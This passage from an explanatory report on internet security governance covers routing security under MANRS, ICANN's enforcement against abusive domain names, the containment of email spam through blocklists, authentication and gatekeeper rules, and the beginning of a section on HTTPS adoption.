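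It is hard to know how much of this MANRS caused, because careful operators are more likely to join. The signed share rose sharply after 2020, when MANRS opened a program for content companies and Amazon and Cloudflare joined. But Amazon had its own reasons, since attackers had hijacked its addresses in 2018. For source filtering, where members have little to gain, Luckie and colleagues found no difference between members and networks in general. In tests that visitors to a network probably ran, forged packets escaped from 25 percent of member networks and 22 percent of networks in general. In tests that members probably ran on themselves, forged packets escaped from only 11 percent.

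MANRS also does little to punish members that break their promises. The Internet Society sends members private monthly reports and declines to name those that fall short. Du and colleagues contacted six large members with problems and heard back from five. Three had read the reports but wanted more useful detail, and the contacts at the other two did not know the reports existed.

### Putting the filter where it pays

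Operators have a commercial reason to ignore the rule on customers' routes. Qin and colleagues studied only networks already seen passing on invalid routes, so their results don't estimate how common the problem is across the whole internet. Of the networks in the study that had customers, 61 percent had passed on invalid routes from those customers. In a survey of 82 operators, 44 percent said they lacked the time to set up checking everywhere, and 23 percent said some customers did not want their routes dropped. A carrier suffers little from passing on a customer's false route but may lose the customer by blocking it, so b can be negative for that carrier.

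Networks can also check the routes that come from their own providers. Qin and colleagues compared the options in 10,000 simulations, each with a false route from a randomly chosen network. When 40 percent of networks checked only routes from customers, as MANRS asks, the number of networks that accepted the false route fell by 25 percent on average. When the same share checked only routes from providers, it fell by 41 percent, probably because most networks have few or no customers and receive distant routes from their providers. Checking both reduced it by 61 percent, so the result concerns which check a busy operator should add first. Checking providers' routes also avoids most of the commercial conflict, because a network can protect itself this way without offending its paying customers.

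In *A path forward*, Clark, Testart and colleagues (2024) want to make protection something that providers can sell. They propose a "zone of trust", a connected group of networks that check routes where they enter the group. Suppose a member has a customer that holds 192.0.2.0/24. The member confirms that the customer may announce this block, marks the route as verified and passes it to other members. If the member can't verify a route because it came through several outside networks, it passes the route on without the mark. When members receive both a verified and an unverified route to the same block, they must choose the verified one. So if an attacker outside the group forges a path to 192.0.2.0/24, members will still use the real route. A forged route to a smaller block inside it could still get through, unless the customer has also signed a ROA.

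Only customers of the zone's members get this protection, and they don't have to install anything. A company worried about hijacks would have a reason to pick a member, which is the customer's demand in the table. Members would share their routing data so auditors could look for false marks, and a member that cheated would lose the right to mark routes.

Clark and colleagues calculate that the connected part of MANRS already has 28,592 customer networks, more than a third of those on the internet. The zone could cover that many networks, but it is unclear whether customers would choose a provider because it belonged to the zone. Under an earlier plan, proposed by Gill, Schapira and Goldberg in 2011, a few of the largest carriers would adopt secure routing and prefer secure routes, and others would follow to win back traffic. Work published two years later concluded that the plan would fail,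 because carriers would choose a route through a paying customer over a more secure one. Members of a zone would have to promise not to do this. claffy, Luckie and Testart (2025), in *A path forward*, were still presenting the zone as a proposal.

### Registries and governments

Many routes can get signed authorizations quickly when one organization does the work for everyone. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that the share of Chinese routes with route origin authorizations (ROAs) rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 81 percent by July. The national registry, CNNIC, published the records for the country's major providers. The number of authorizations rose from 2,336 to 95,535, and a single file for China Mobile grew from 69 entries to 19,975.

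A country with a few dominant carriers and one national registry can coordinate in a way that tens of thousands of independent networks cannot. Signing was also easier than checking the routes a network receives, which is the part that protects others. The figures do not measure whether Chinese networks do this checking.

The US telecommunications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), opened an inquiry into routing security in February 2022. Clark and colleagues report that the Departments of Homeland Security, Defense and Justice urged the FCC to act, while others warned about the risks of regulation. *Notice of Ex Parte Meeting, Secure Internet Routing* (Claffy, 2023) records a discussion of the inquiry with FCC staff. In June 2024 the FCC proposed requiring broadband providers to write plans for securing their routing, and the largest providers to report on their progress.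 Neither the inquiry nor the proposal required any network to filter, so they do not show what a mandate would do.

Making networks pay for the attacks they let out would address the problem directly, but Luckie and colleagues see two obstacles. Victims can rarely prove where forged traffic came from, and US law generally does not hold networks responsible for traffic that passes through them. They think the only likely way to reach the remaining networks is for equipment makers to turn source filtering on by default. In the game, this would bring c close to zero, and an operator who didn't want to filter would have to turn it off.

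### The case for informal norms

Some people doubt that the problem needs any of this. Operators depend on each other every day, and the quick repair of the YouTube outage in 2008 suggests that they take their obligations seriously. A writer on CircleID (2014) argued that operators' actual incentives don't fit the comparison with an overused commons. Carrying attack traffic uses bandwidth, which costs money, and training and better tools make filters cheaper to apply.

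The strongest evidence for this view is that about three quarters of tested networks do filter forged addresses, although the game predicts almost none would. Lone and colleagues (2020) call this level of compliance remarkable. China Telecom may be another example. It caused several major route leaks before joining MANRS in late 2020, and Kentik knows of none by a Chinese carrier since.

About a quarter of networks let out packets with forged source addresses, about the same share as in 2013, despite years of training and appeals. Whether informal norms are enough seems to depend on how many networks have to follow them. A few willing carriers can stop a false route from spreading, but they can do much less about forged addresses, because an attacker needs only a handful of networks that don't filter.

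## How is an abusive domain name removed?

A network that lets out forged packets is accountable mainly to neighboring networks, but a domain name that imitates a bank works only while a chain of companies keeps it in their records. Most of those companies have contracts that require them to act against certain kinds of abuse. Switching off a name is therefore easy, but doing so before people lose money is much harder, as is keeping the same criminal from buying another name an hour later.

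### The chain of contracts

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California nonprofit, coordinates the root of DNS. It contracts with a registry for each generic top-level domain, such as .com or .shop, and the registry keeps the master list of names under that domain. Registries usually leave sales to registrars such as GoDaddy and Namecheap, which need ICANN's accreditation to sell names under these domains. The customer, or registrant, agrees to the registrar's terms.

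ICANN can therefore hold a registrar to its contract, and the registrar can suspend a customer who breaks its terms. Country-code domains such as .de are the main exception. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński et al., 2025) explains that their registries have no contract with ICANN on handling abuse and instead follow local rules and their own policies.

The company that hosts a website may be outside this chain. Suspending a name stops people from finding the site by that name, but the site stays on its server, and its owner can point a new name at it.

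### From report to suspension

ICANN's *Advisory* on the contracts gives the example of somebody who registers the name "loginexamplecreditunion" and puts up a copy of a credit union's login page. DNSSEC, which adds signatures to DNS answers, would not help, because the name belongs to the person who registered it. Six days after the registration, the credit union sends the registry a screenshot of the page asking for passwords.

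The registry can disable the name directly, with a setting called serverHold, or send the evidence to the registrar, which knows more about the customer. In the example, the registry reviews the report within two business days and gives the registrar a deadline. The registrar investigates and applies its own version of the setting, clientHold. Either setting removes the name from the list the registry publishes, so resolvers can no longer find an address for it. The registrar may also lock the name so the customer cannot move it to another registrar and reactivate it.

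Registrars have long had to publish a contact for abuse reports and investigate the reports they receive. Since April 5, 2024, a registrar with enough evidence to reasonably conclude that a name is being used for abuse must also "promptly take the appropriate mitigation action(s)" needed to stop or disrupt it. Registries have a similar duty but can meet it by referring the case to the registrar. A commentary published on CircleID (2023) welcomed the change as a minimum standard that would reduce free riding.

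Neither contract sets a deadline, and ICANN decides case by case what counts as prompt action. If a registrar does nothing, the registry can step in, and whoever reported the name can complain to ICANN. ICANN first asks the registrar privately for its records and an explanation. If that doesn't resolve the complaint, ICANN publishes a notice of breach and can eventually suspend or end the registrar's accreditation.

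This process is too slow to protect the victims of a given phishing page. The DNS Research Federation's *Are DNS Abuse Mitigation Efforts Keeping Up?* (2025) cites research finding that malicious names last four to six hours on average. The federation found that registrars and registries disabled 11 percent of names within 24 hours of a phishing or malware report in September 2024, and 22 percent in March 2025. The share disabled within a week rose from 18 to 48 percent, and the average time to disable a name was eight days.

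Nosyk and colleagues measured an average of only about an hour, but they included just the names that were registered no more than 90 days before the report and that a registrar or registry suspended within a month. The federation's count apparently includes legitimate owners' hacked websites, which a registrar often should not suspend, and it counts a name again if it is reported again on another day. Together, the two results suggest that registrars remove the most obvious phishing names quickly and leave many other reported names up for days.

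Nosyk and colleagues also tested whether reporting a name speeds up its removal. They notified 22 registrars about 768 phishing names. These names stayed up for 70 minutes on average, compared with 61 minutes for names they did not report. The registrars may already have been receiving the same lists of phishing sites. Because the study left out names that were not suspended, it could not show whether a report makes suspension more likely.

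### Enforcement since 2024

In the new duty's first 20 months, ICANN opened 463 investigations under it and issued four notices of breach, according to its *Contractual Compliance Update* (2026). By April 2026 it had opened nearly 530 investigations, which contributed directly to action against more than 25,000 abusive names, according to *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026) by the registrar NiceNIC.

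These numbers are small compared with the problem. Interisle's *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* (2026) reports that customers registered nearly 85 million generic names in 2025, and that 8.5 million of them were on blocklists by mid-May 2026. Interisle, a consulting firm, estimates that criminals bought about 16.8 million of the year's names, or 20 percent. This estimate depends on projections, and critics consider a blocklist entry, which is a third party's accusation, too weak a basis for calling a name malicious.

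ICANN argues that it has its main effect by making companies change their procedures. After receiving the first notice of breach, a registry adopted new systems that detected and dealt with more than 450,000 malicious names within a few months. This is the most impressive result ICANN has reported, though it is unclear how many of those names the registry would have caught anyway.

Complaints from the public are a poor guide to where ICANN should look. From July 2025 to June 2026, it closed 14,018 abuse complaints and rejected 13,543 of them as invalid (ICANN, 2026). The names in rejected complaints can still be harmful, because ICANN checks whether a complaint falls within its contracts and whether the registrar did its duty. Some people also complain to ICANN on the same day they first contact the registrar.

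Abuse is concentrated enough that ICANN can act more directly, against individual companies. Five registrars sold half of the blocklisted names registered in 2025, and in a letter to ICANN, Rose and Aaron (2026) mention one registrar where 88 percent of new names ended up on blocklists. In January 2026, ICANN sent a breach notice to MainReg, a fast-growing Bulgarian registrar. The journalist Kevin Murphy (2026) reported in *Half of registrar's domains are abusive, ICANN says* that more than half of MainReg's names appeared to be abusive. ICANN's *Proactive DNS Abuse Mitigation Enforcement Framework* (2026) sets out a plan to review companies where abuse is concentrated or removal is slow, without waiting for complaints.

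ICANN does end contracts, but often for simpler reasons. It sent termination notices to eleven registrars in April 2026, and its *Contractual Compliance Report* (2026) gives unpaid fees as the main cause.

### What attracts abusive registrations

A registrar earns the same fee from a criminal as from anyone else, while the victims are the ones harmed by the crime. Stricter checks may also drive away honest customers. To find out which practices attract criminals, Nosyk and colleagues studied 14,474 domain names that phishers registered through 31 registrars. They used a statistical model to compare the number of malicious names at each combination of registrar and top-level domain, holding the other practices in the model constant.

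| Practice | Difference in the number of malicious names |
|---|---|
| Each dollar of discount | 49% more |
| Each dollar off the registration price | 7% more |
| Software access (an API) for creating accounts or registering names | 401% more |
| Free web hosting | 88% more |
| Restrictions on who may register, such as identity checks | 63% fewer |
| Checking an email address or phone number before the sale | 70% fewer |
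| Leaving malicious names up longer | Almost none |

A registrar with an API would have about five times as many malicious names as an otherwise similar one without one. An API lets a program open accounts and buy names in bulk, which also gets around discount limits of one name per customer. Each dollar of discount goes with 1.49 times as many malicious names, so a $2 discount goes with about 2.2 times as many (1.49 × 1.49).

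These figures probably overstate how much the practices appeal to criminals specifically. The model does not adjust for how many names each registrar sells, and a registrar with low prices and good tools will attract more customers of every kind. In a second model, which compared malicious names with legitimate ones, each dollar of discount raised the odds that a name was malicious by only 1.3 percent, and restrictions lowered them by 19 percent. ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025) warns that these are correlations. Denmark's .dk and China's .cn both require identity checks, but .dk has little abuse and .cn is among the most abused domains.

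China's experience also suggests that criminals move when one provider tightens its rules. Nosyk and colleagues cite earlier research on the .cn registry, which began asking for formal documents and raised its minimum price from about 15 cents to $10. Spam names under .cn then fell sharply, but the spammers switched to other top-level domains. A registrar that acts alone may therefore lose sales without reducing total abuse by much. Rules that bind all registrars avoid this problem within the generic domains, although criminals can still turn to country-code domains, hacked websites or stolen identities.

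Two such rules are under discussion. The Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), which develops ICANN's policies for generic domains, started work on them in December 2025. At present, a registrar that finds one phishing name does not have to check whether the same customer owns 200 more, so a criminal may lose only one name at a time. The GNSO's *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (August 2026) proposes requiring the registrar to look for related names, using signs such as a shared account or a common naming pattern. The registrar would search only its own customers' names, so a criminal who bought names from ten registrars would face ten separate investigations, each starting only when that registrar had evidence against one of the names. The proposal still needs approval from the GNSO's council and ICANN's board. The other rule would restrict access to APIs, and the GNSO deferred the start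 of that work.

### Conficker

In November 2008, long before any of these duties existed, a worm called Conficker began to spread among Windows computers, mainly through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed a month earlier. Infected computers needed a way to receive orders. A fixed domain name would have been easy to suspend, so every infected computer used the date to calculate the same list of 250 new names each day and tried to contact them all. The worm's creators could calculate the list in advance and had to register only one name on it, while the defenders had to block all 250 every day.

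Security researchers took the program apart, worked out the future lists and at first bought many of the names themselves. In February 2009, Microsoft, ICANN and several registries and security companies announced a coalition that became known as the Conficker Working Group. Registries blocked the names before anyone could buy them, or pointed them at the researchers' servers, which could count the infected computers that connected.

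The worm's creators responded in March with a version that would generate 50,000 names a day from April 1, spread over 110 top-level domains. Each infected computer would try 500 of them a day, so a single name left unblocked would let the creators reach about 1 percent of the computers that day. Most of the 110 were country-code domains, and ICANN had no authority over their registries. ICANN and the working group had to find the right person at each one and ask for help, and nearly all agreed within a few weeks. They also had to avoid blocking names that already had innocent owners, such as one on the worm's lists that belonged to Southwest Airlines.

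Nothing notable happened on April 1. But the new version could also pass files directly between infected computers without using DNS, and about a week later its creators used this method to install a spam program and fake antivirus software on some of the machines. Blocking the names had still deprived them of their main way to control millions of computers, and they eventually abandoned the network.

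The coalition could not repair the computers. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015), Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten found that nearly a million were still infected six years later, and that national cleanup centers had made no visible difference. As with the Morris worm, only the people in charge of each machine could remove the program, and many of them probably did not know it was there.

ICANN now has a procedure for such cases. In one example from the *Advisory*, the police warn a registry about a botnet (a group of infected computers under an attacker's control) that generates its own domain names. Within six hours of confirming this, the registry redirects the existing names and creates the missing ones so that nobody else can. Registries normally need a waiver from ICANN to create names themselves, but in an emergency ICANN can grant it afterward.

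### The objection to policing through names

A registrar can suspend only a whole domain name, along with every page, email address and subdomain that depends on it. In February 2011, US authorities investigating child abuse images seized mooo.com, a name that a free service shared among its users. About 84,000 unrelated sites went down, and visitors saw a notice accusing the owners of trafficking in such images. The authorities restored the name within days.

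The new duty allows a gentler response. The *Advisory* describes a car dealer's three-year-old site with a phishing page on one franchisee's subdomain. The registrar concludes that somebody has probably hacked the site, so it leaves the domain name active and gives the owner a deadline to remove the page.

A more serious worry is that governments and companies will use the chain of contracts against speech or each other. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke the .ru domain. ICANN refused, saying its role was to keep the internet working, not to impose sanctions. That was ICANN's choice, and a different board or a court order might lead to a different decision.

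Defenders of the 2024 amendments reply that the new duty covers only five technical harms: malware, botnets, phishing, pharming (secretly redirecting users to fraudulent sites) and spam that delivers any of the other four. According to another commentary on CircleID, noncommercial groups at ICANN had pressed for a clear definition. The definition keeps disputes over politics and copyright out of the new duty. Registrars still have to judge some content, since they often need to look at a page to tell whether it is phishing, but they are judging whether the page deceives people about who runs it.

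A narrow definition does not help a registrant whom the registrar suspects by mistake. The August 2026 proposal makes such mistakes more likely, because unrelated customers may share a reseller or a privacy service and look like one person. Under the proposal, registrars should guard against these errors, but registrants get no separate right of appeal. In the working group's May meeting, recorded in GNSO's *DNS Abuse PDP1-May11* (2026), one participant argued that any policy that could harm registrants should offer them a remedy. Government and commercial representatives considered the question outside the group's task.

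## How was email spam contained, and at what cost?

A registrar that ignores phishing can lose its contract with ICANN, but email has no such chain of contracts. Anyone can set up a mail server and start sending to strangers. Receivers contained spam mainly by refusing it. Sowell (2018), in *The Role of Norms in Internet Security*, puts unwanted mail at 90 percent or more of all email, yet most of it never reaches a mailbox. The drawback is that a few very large providers now set the conditions for sending mail, and a sender they refuse by mistake has little recourse.

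### Why spam paid

Sending one more email costs almost nothing. In 2004, Laurie and Clayton's *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* put the price of sending spam at about 0.005 cents a message, so an advertiser could reach a million people for $50. About 0.003 percent of recipients bought something, so the campaign would make 30 sales and break even if each earned $1.67. By comparison, a mortgage lead was worth about $50. Recipients bore most of the burden, since the average user was getting about 80 spam messages a day and 45 legitimate ones.

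SMTP did not verify the sender's name, so spammers had no reputation to lose. A spammer who annoyed a million people one day could email them again the next under another name, including the name of a company they trusted.

### Relays, blocklists and filters

Early spammers sent mail through other people's servers. Many servers still forwarded mail for strangers, so a spammer could give one of these "open relays" a single message with a long list of recipients and leave it to deliver all the copies. Administrators gradually closed the relays by setting their servers to forward mail only for their own users.

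Spammers then found other machines to send through. Clayton's talk *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not To Work* (2004) lists open proxies (badly configured programs that pass on anyone's connection) as the next stage, followed by malware that sent spam from home computers. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues write in *Click Trajectories* that the closing of open mail servers and the spread of blocklists pushed spammers toward botnets. Some hijacked routes to send from addresses not yet on any blocklist.

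A blocklist is a published list of addresses or names that others choose to refuse. When a machine connects to deliver mail, the receiving server looks up the machine's numeric address in the list, usually through a DNS query, and can close the connection before the message arrives. The organization Spamhaus runs several blocklists, including one of infected computers and one of address ranges, such as home connections, that should not be delivering mail directly. Its evidence comes from mail providers around the world and from trap email addresses that no real person uses. Each receiver decides which lists to use, so Spamhaus cannot block mail itself, and a list has an effect only as long as receivers trust it.

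Content filters examine the message itself. Suppose 6,500 of 10,000 messages are spam, about the share in 2004, and the word "pills" appears in 4 percent of the spam and 0.2 percent of the rest. Then 260 spam messages and 7 legitimate ones contain the word, so a message containing it has a 97 percent chance of being spam. A filter combines many such clues and learns new ones when users mark messages as spam. Spammers respond by changing their wording or putting the text in a picture. Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) describes a return of picture spam that March.

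Providers usually start with the checks that take little computation. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) reports that at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers, these early checks removed between 32 and 56 percent of spam before it reached the content filter.

These defenses spread without much outside pressure because a provider that installed a filter protected its own users the same day. In the adoption game, this means the provider's own benefit from adopting (b) was larger than its cost (c).

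### Checking the sender's name

Filters still could not verify that a message showing a bank's address came from the bank. Three standards now let the receiver check. Suppose a criminal owns the domain mailer.example and runs a server at the address 203.0.113.9. The criminal sends Alice a message that appears to come from billing@bank.example.

An email carries two sender addresses. Alice sees the one in the From line. If servers cannot deliver the message, they return it to the other, called the envelope address, which Alice normally doesn't see. The criminal puts bank.example in the From line and mailer.example in the envelope address.

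Alice's provider first applies the Sender Policy Framework (SPF). The owner of a domain publishes a DNS record listing the servers that may send mail with that domain in the envelope. The provider looks up the record for mailer.example and finds 203.0.113.9 on the list, so the message passes.

With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending server digitally signs the text and some of the headers on behalf of a domain, and the receiver checks the signature using the public key in that domain's DNS records. The criminal signs as mailer.example, so the message passes again, because the signature shows only that mailer.example's server signed it.

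The third standard, Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance (DMARC), catches the forgery. It requires the domain in the From line to match at least one of the domains that passed the first two checks. Neither matches, so the message fails. The provider then checks whether the bank has asked receivers to take no action on such mail, treat it as suspicious or reject it.

| Domains the criminal uses | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
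|---|---|---|---|
| bank.example in the From line, mailer.example elsewhere | Pass | Pass | Fail, because neither domain matches the From line |
| bank.example in the From line and the envelope, no signature | Fail, because the bank's list omits the server | No valid signature | Fail |
| bank-billing.example everywhere, newly registered by the criminal | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Genuine mail can fail too. If a university forwards the bank's message to Alice's personal account, it arrives from a server that the bank never listed. The DKIM signature may survive, but a mailing list that adds a line to the bottom of the message will break it. A bank that asks receivers to reject mail that fails may lose some real messages. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* exempts forwarded and mailing-list messages from the matching rule, but requires them to carry a record of earlier servers' checks.

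The last row of the table shows why authentication is different from trust. A spammer can publish all the right records for a domain that costs less than a dollar. The checks give a provider a name to which it can attach a reputation, based on how long the domain has been sending mail and how often users report that mail. Without the checks, a spammer could use the bank's good reputation or ruin it.

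A spammer can still abandon a domain with a bad reputation and buy a new one, so providers distrust senders with no history. CircleID cites research on mail servers, rather than domains, which found that a machine that had just started sending mail had more than a 95 percent chance of sending spam. Distrust is reasonable at those odds, but it also affects honest newcomers.

### Charging senders in computation

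Another proposal, made by Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor in 1992, would have required the sender's computer to solve a puzzle for every message instead of charging money. In a later version called hashcash, the computer combines the recipient's address, the time and a trial number, and feeds them to a function whose output looks random. It changes the number until the output starts with enough zeros. Getting twenty binary zeros takes about a million tries (2<sup>20</sup>), but the recipient can check the answer with one calculation. The solution doesn't work for any other recipient. At ten seconds a puzzle, an ordinary user would barely notice the work, but a million messages would keep one computer busy for 116 days.

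Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be, first assuming that spammers buy their own computers. Each machine costs about $1 a day to own and run, and a spammer with 100 machines might want another $1 a day from each as income. If puzzles made spam scarce, its price might return to an earlier high of 0.1 cents a message, and a machine would bring in the $2 by sending 2,000 messages a day. To hold a machine to that number, each puzzle would have to take at least 43 seconds.

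But spammers were already using other people's machines. People were sending about 25 billion legitimate messages a day, so limiting spam to 1 percent of that number would allow 250 million spam messages a day. If spammers controlled a million stolen machines, each could send 250 of those messages, so each puzzle would have to take 346 seconds, nearly six minutes.

An average computer sent about 60 messages a day, not counting mailing lists, and would have needed almost six hours to solve its puzzles. Many customers sent far more than the average or sent their mail in bursts. Laurie and Clayton checked one day's records for about 50,000 customers of a British provider and found that a limit of 11 messages an hour, roughly what the six-minute puzzle allows, would have delayed 13 percent of them. Clayton summarized the problem in a mailing-list post, *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a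 BlockChain*: "Basically the bad guys have more computers than the good guys".

A later proposal combined the puzzles with reputation, so that established senders would have less work. Laurie and Clayton had expected such hybrids to be complex and fragile. According to CircleID, Dwork also came to agree that hijacked machines had made the original idea unusable.

### Disconnecting McColo

Many botnets were vulnerable because they relied on a few servers for instructions. Several of the largest used servers at McColo, a hosting company in California. On November 11, 2008, McColo's two carriers, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, disconnected it after Brian Krebs of the *Washington Post* showed them evidence of what its customers were doing. The computers in those botnets remained infected but stopped receiving instructions to send spam.

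Estimates of the effect varied widely. Google's *2008* (2009), a review of the year in spam, reports a 70 percent fall. Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust* puts the fall at about 60 percent and mentions other estimates from 5 to 90 percent. Spamhaus suspects that the low figures came from receivers who counted only the spam that got past their blocklists. Those lists already stopped most botnet spam, so its disappearance made little difference to the amount that got through.

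Clayton's measurements support this explanation. After the disconnection, the number of messages blocklists caught fell by a larger proportion than total spam did. Rejections of mail to nonexistent addresses dropped from as many as 900,000 a day to about 50,000. People whose providers already filtered well may have noticed much less change than the headlines suggested.

The spam soon came back. On November 15, McColo found another carrier for a few hours, and the infected computers started sending again. Two weeks after the shutdown, volumes were rising. In Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels bounce back* (2008), one company estimated them at less than half the old level and another at about two thirds. By the second half of March 2009, spam had returned to its earlier volume, according to Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009). *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) found some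 reduction in 87 percent of the regions that sent spam, but also that the total had recovered.

Later disconnections reduced spam for even less time. Google reported that spam recovered in less than a month after the hosting company 3FN went offline, and in two days after Real Host did. Spammers may have learned from McColo to avoid depending on one host. Google suggested in 2009 that they were building sturdier botnets and running them below full capacity to avoid attention.

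### Following the payments

Spammers also need to get paid. Levchenko and colleagues collected nearly a billion web links from spam between August and October 2010. They identified who ran the linked shops selling drugs, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software, and bought some of the goods.

In one example, a botnet called Grum sent an email advertising Viagra. The link used a domain from a Russian registrar, a name server in China and a web server in Brazil. The payment page was in Turkey, and the money went to Azerigazbank in Azerbaijan. Ten days later, the pills arrived from a supplier in Chennai, India.

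Most of these services were easy to replace. One registrar handled almost 40 percent of the advertised domains, but a spammer could buy new names elsewhere within minutes. Banks were harder to replace. Three of them handled payments for more than 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods, weighted by spam volume. Opening a new account took days or weeks, and few banks knowingly accepted such customers. When the researchers kept buying for another four months, several sellers had changed banks, but only one bank was new to the study.

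Researchers proposed that US banks that issue credit cards refuse certain payments to a list of banks that handled spammers' sales. Investigators could update the list by making test purchases. The proposal would have extended blocklisting from mail servers to banks. It could also have raised political objections, since some of the goods may have been legal where the banks were located. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) cautioned that closing the three banks would not end spam, because spammers had recovered from large setbacks before. The 95 percent figure also excludes spam that sells nothing, such as phishing.

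Companies later used a similar method to defend their trademarks. They bought counterfeit goods to identify the seller's account and then complained to Visa or another card network. When one software maker pursued these accounts persistently from late 2011, most of the sellers it targeted had to change banks or stop taking cards. But McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* describes how the sellers' payment handlers learned to screen out test purchases, partly by sharing blocklists of suspected investigators.

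### Norms among operators

The carriers disconnected McColo without a court order. In *Internet Security without Law*, Dourado (2012) argues that network operators enforce security well because they can cut off a network without going to court. More than 99.5 percent of 142,210 surveyed agreements to exchange traffic between networks were informal, so a network can quickly disconnect from another that tolerates abuse. Dourado opposes making providers legally liable for malware on their networks, because providers might then share less information with each other, and large networks might refuse to connect with small ones.

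Sowell describes a more gradual form of pressure among mail providers and blocklist operators, who know each other and meet in industry groups. A new marketing company that breaks the rules out of ignorance is listed, gets advice and is removed once it stops. A network that usually fixes problems quickly may get a private warning instead. If a hosting company keeps accepting spammers, the blocklist operator lists more and more of its addresses, until mail from its honest customers also bounces. Those customers complain or leave, which gives the company a reason to act.

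This pressure works by harming innocent people, so it has little effect on a host with no honest customers left. Some hosts charge criminals up to ten times the usual price to ignore complaints about them. When the pressure fails, Sowell says, the operators need the police, who can arrest the people behind the abuse.

McColo is weaker evidence for informal enforcement than Dourado suggests. Spamhaus and others had been warning about McColo for several years, but it took a newspaper investigation to get its carriers to act. Hurricane Electric, one of those carriers, says it ended its connections within an hour of seeing the evidence. Dourado thinks the carriers risked losing their own connections if they kept McColo as a customer, but cites no network that threatened this.

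### When the largest providers set the rules

A gatekeeper is a party that controls a point so many others rely on that its conditions work as rules for everyone. Gmail is the clearest case in email, with more than 2.5 billion users (Wen, 2024, *Email scams surge over the holiday*). Most businesses need to reach Gmail users, so they have to meet Google's conditions even if they use a different email provider.

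*New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023), published in October, announced requirements for bulk senders that would begin the following February. Yahoo backed the same changes. Google defines a bulk sender as anyone who sends about 5,000 messages in a day to personal Gmail accounts. It adds up all the messages from one main domain, so 2,500 from a shop's ordinary address and 2,500 from its promotions address are enough. Anyone who reaches the threshold once is permanently classed as a bulk sender. Yahoo chose not to give a number and told Mailgun, an email delivery company, that anyone who regularly sends mass mail should assume the rules apply.

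Bulk senders to Gmail must use both SPF and DKIM, publish a DMARC record and match the From line to at least one of the verified domains. Marketing messages need a one-click unsubscribe option. Senders should keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1 percent and never let it reach 0.3 percent, which is 15 reports for 5,000 messages. Google tightened enforcement in November 2025 and may now reject outright any messages that fail the technical requirements.

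Microsoft adopted similar rules for Outlook.com and its other consumer services on May 5, 2025, also with a threshold of 5,000 messages a day. It first planned to send failing mail to the junk folder. Windows Report's *Microsoft brings strict rules for bulk sending of Outlook emails* quotes its later decision to reject the mail instead, so that neither sender nor recipient would wonder why it had gone to junk.

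In the adoption game, mail providers that enforce these rules are the large neighbors that refuse traffic from anyone who doesn't adopt. MANRS can do little to members that break their promises, but a mail provider can refuse each message that fails its checks. Senders responded quickly. A simpler Gmail requirement, introduced in 2022, had already cut the number of unauthenticated messages that users received by 75 percent, according to Kumaran. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* cites Google's figures for the bulk-sender rules, which show a further 65 percent fall, or 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024. If the percentage and the count cover the same period, about 140 billion such messages still arrived.

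These numbers measure authentication, and it is unclear how much fraud the rules prevented. A criminal who registers bank-billing.example can meet the technical requirements. Gmail also accepts a DMARC record that asks receivers to take no action against mail that forges a company's domain. The limit on spam reports is harder for a spammer to meet, but Google's published figures do not separate its effect from that of the other rules.

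### The price of relying on gatekeepers

Google began applying its rules four months after announcing them. ICANN's proposal to make registrars look for related abusive domain names took about eight months just to reach an initial report. But ICANN publishes its drafts and lets registrars, governments and users debate them, while most senders had no say in Gmail's rules. In Mailgun's survey, 37 percent of senders were not at all familiar with the new requirements, though many of them may have been too small for the rules to apply.

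Large email providers don't all apply the same test, so a sender has to satisfy each one separately and keep up with changes at all of them. Gmail and Microsoft both require SPF and DKIM, but according to an answer on Microsoft's help forum, Outlook.com rejected one company's mail because its DKIM signature had failed, even though the mail had passed SPF and DMARC.

Providers also make mistakes. On its support site for senders, Microsoft acknowledged a problem that might be causing it to reject mail from certain addresses at higher rates, and asked those affected to keep submitting tickets. Kumaran says that Gmail blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. That figure does not show how many of the blocked messages are legitimate, but if one in 10,000 were, about 1.5 million legitimate messages would be lost every day.

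Senders have few ways to appeal. Google says that only bulk senders that meet all its requirements are eligible for help with delivery problems. A sender whose spam report rate exceeds 0.3 percent has to keep it below that level for seven days in a row before asking for help. Small senders face fewer formal requirements, but Google's wording seems to exclude them from this help. A club that runs its own server may send too little mail to build a good reputation, and it may share a block of addresses with a spammer. Its simplest solution is to pay a large provider to send its mail, which concentrates email further.

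## Why did web encryption spread while other security upgrades stalled?

Browser makers used their power over websites to help spread HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's protocol, to nearly all visits to public sites. Google has similar power to set rules for email because most businesses need to reach Gmail users. Nobody puts comparable pressure on domain owners to adopt DNSSEC. Fewer than one domain name in ten uses it, although the IETF published the current version in 2005. Bucknall and colleagues argue that agent protocols such as MCP will be just as hard to secure if their developers leave the work until later.

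### What each upgrade protects

The web's original protocol, HTTP, sends pages in plain text, so anyone who controls part of the connection, such as the owner of a café's wireless network, can read or change them. HTTPS encrypts the connection and requires the site to prove its domain name with a certificate. To get one, the site's owner shows a certificate authority that they control the name, and the authority signs a certificate linking the name to the site's public key. Each browser has a list of authorities whose signatures it accepts.

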